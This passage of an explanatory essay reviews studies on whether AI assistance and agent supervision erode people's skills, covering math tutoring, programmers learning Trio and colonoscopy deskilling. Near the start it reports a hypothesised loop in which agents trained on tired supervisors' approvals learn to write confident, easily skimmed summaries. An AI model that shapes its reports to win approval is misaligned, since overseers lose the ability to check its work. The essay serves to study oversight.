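Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise agents for a long time get worse at it. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat users' approvals as a sign of success when training or evaluating a system. If tired supervisors approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training on those approvals could produce agents that write more of them.

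This position paper presents no new experiment, and the evidence it cites covers several different problems. These include inattention, such as when users approve so many prompts that they stop reading them, and shortcuts, such as when developers assume an agent has followed its plan. The paper also cites a study that found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who used AI to write essays.

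None of these findings establishes that anyone lost a skill, so the feedback loop remains a hypothesis. A bored supervisor may recover after a break, and a developer who takes a shortcut may still know how to check properly. Lower brain activity while someone does a task with help is weak evidence of what they could do later without it. Researchers can show a loss only by measuring people's unaided work.

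Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that it will fail.

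### Doing well with help and learning from it

People can do better work with help and still learn less from it. To measure learning, researchers have to take the help away:

effect on learning = later unaided score after practice with help − later unaided score after practice without help

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) measured performance and learning among nearly 1,000 high school students. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions designed to protect learning, and a third had no AI. The practice covered about 15 percent of the curriculum in each of three grades. Students were later graded on work they did without AI.

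| Group | Practice with AI, compared with no AI | Later work without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Most of the loss disappeared |

If students without AI scored 40 percent both times (an invented figure), students with GPT Base would have scored about 59 percent in practice and 33 percent afterwards. The researchers think these students used the AI as a "crutch". They often asked for answers and copied them, including wrong ones. GPT Tutor made students attempt the problems themselves, which protected their learning. Their gain in practice was much larger than with GPT Base, but it did not carry over to their later work.

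The students did not notice the difference, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Those with GPT Base felt they had learned as much as their classmates, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better. A page of correct answers, like a polished lecture, is a misleading clue to what a student knows. A supervisor could make the same mistake if her agent handled receipts correctly for a year and she took that as a sign that she understood the tax rules.

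This experiment used GPT-4, which is now an old model. A current model would give students fewer wrong answers to copy, but copying right answers is hardly better practice than copying wrong ones.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested adults on tasks closer to a supervisor's work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Trio lets a program do several things at once, and one task was to write a timer that kept counting while other functions ran. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution.

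Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on understanding the library's concepts, reading code that used it and finding errors in such code. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The effect size was 0.74, so the average programmer without AI outscored about 77 percent of those with it. The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group ran out of time.

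The gap was largest in debugging, the skill a supervisor most needs to find out why an agent's code fails. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, while those with AI ran into one. Programmers learned about the library from some of these errors. For example, Python gives a warning if a program calls a Trio function without waiting for it to finish, and a programmer who works out what the warning means has learned one of Trio's main ideas.

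Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
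| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

On these figures, the 12 people who asked for explanations or asked about concepts averaged about 69 percent, about the same as programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 percent. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with, and those who asked for repeated fixes may have done so because they were already lost. The top score also comes from only two people.

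Programmers in the AI group rated their own learning lower than the others did, and some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. Using AI therefore does not always give people a false sense of mastery, though these programmers rated themselves after the quiz, which may have shown them the gaps.

The session took about an hour, so it can't show what happens over a career. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because an agent's user doesn't have to work out what to ask at each step. That is plausible, but their experiment tested only a chat assistant.

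### Why other experiments disagree

AI help can either reduce or improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises trials with 1,222 participants in which help improved immediate performance but harmed later unaided performance (d of about −0.42), mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. It also describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when access ended.

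These results fit the pattern among Shen and Tamkin's programmers. Students in the Berlin experiment also learned more when they could question an AI tutor freely. But in each experiment, people chose what to ask. The comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor is stronger evidence that the kind of help matters, because there the researchers controlled which kind people got.

### Doctors who already had the skill

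The students and programmers were learning something new. Researchers have used colonoscopy to study whether experienced people lose skills. In this procedure, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had almost 28 years' experience on average. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before, the doctors had found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

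*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling in only one study, a before-and-after comparison of colonoscopies in Poland. This design can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period, such as the large increase in the doctors' workload. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

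Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas. He doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they inspect the bowel.

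The study's results on days with AI give more reason for doubt. The same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients on those days, also below the 28.4 percent before AI arrived. Chance could explain the difference, but AI usually raises the rate in randomised trials. A change in patients or workload could explain lower detection both with and without AI. So could a decline in the doctors' own searching, if the software missed some of what they overlooked.

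A later Norwegian trial measured what happened after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The researchers recorded how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
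|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided detection had changed significantly. The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but showed no clear sign of having learned anything lasting from it.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have got used to waiting for the software to mark something. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that such an effect may disappear once the AI is gone. That would be of little help to a supervisor who uses an agent every day, because her position is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

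The Norwegian result is also uncertain. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For this group, that phase was also about 17 months after the first, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Practice could also have hidden a loss in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unaided detection.

In both countries, doctors still examined patients themselves when they had AI. Someone who supervises an agent may stop doing the work altogether, so their skills could fade more than the doctors' did.

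### Skills a supervisor may not need

Losing a skill matters only if people still need it. A commentator quoted by The Hospitalist said that machines have "de-skilled" people in thousands of small ways, mostly to society's benefit, but that no earlier machine could weaken our attention and reason.

The treasurer needs to be able to recognise a date in the wrong tax year if no other record would reveal it, but she doesn't need to be able to add up 1,000 gifts by hand if she can check the total against a bank statement. Shen and Tamkin make a similar distinction for programmers. They expect remembering a command's exact form to matter less as AI writes more code, but debugging, reading code and understanding concepts to remain important for oversight. AI users in their experiment did worse on all three.

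*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, proposes the stricter test of whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. That test is too strict when the agent's work can be checked against an independent record, but more reasonable when the supervisor's own judgement is the only check. The argument for letting some skills go is based mainly on past experience with other machines, and the experiments on AI help don't show which skills a supervisor can safely lose.

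### Learning to supervise by supervising

People may also get better at supervising with practice, even if they get worse at the work itself. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed more hidden defects as it went on, but they received feedback that few supervisors get.

Some research has covered longer periods, including Yu and colleagues' study of code reviewers and Anthropic's data on long-time users of its coding agent. Neither measured whether people became better at finding errors or could still do the work unaided. Shen and Tamkin call for studies of skill over months or years, while Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on how using agents affects people's thinking.

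Such a study would need a comparison group of people who do the work themselves:

effect of supervising on skill = change in supervisors' unaided score − change in unaided score of people doing the work

Volunteers who supervise the agent for six months might improve from 40 to 50 percent on a test of assigning gifts to tax years, while volunteers who prepare receipts by hand improve from 40 to 70 percent. The supervisors would have learned something, but 20 points less than they would have by doing the work. An experienced treasurer who supervises might fall from 90 to 80 percent, while her counterpart who works by hand stays at 90, a loss of 10 points. A study that reported only the supervisors' scores would show the volunteers improving and the treasurer declining, even though the volunteers ended up further behind those who did the work by hand.

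### Help that also teaches

There is better evidence that well-designed help can teach, or at least avoid harm. GPT Tutor prevented most of the loss that came with GPT Base, and the slow, question-asking assistant at Irvine helped beginners most. However, a tutor can withhold an answer so that the student has to find it, whereas an agent that left the receipts for the volunteer to finish would defeat the purpose of having one.

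Supervisors may therefore need to practise separately from the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that organisations test supervisors by planting errors for them to find. The researchers don't test either measure, but practising without AI need not take long. Every month, before looking at the agent's version, the treasurer and the volunteer could each do 50 of the 1,000 gifts by hand, which would take 25 minutes at 30 seconds a gift.

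If the volunteer chooses the gifts at random, the exercise also works as a spot check. When the volunteer's answer differs from the agent's, one of them has made a mistake, and finding out who was wrong gives the volunteer feedback they would not get from reading finished receipts.
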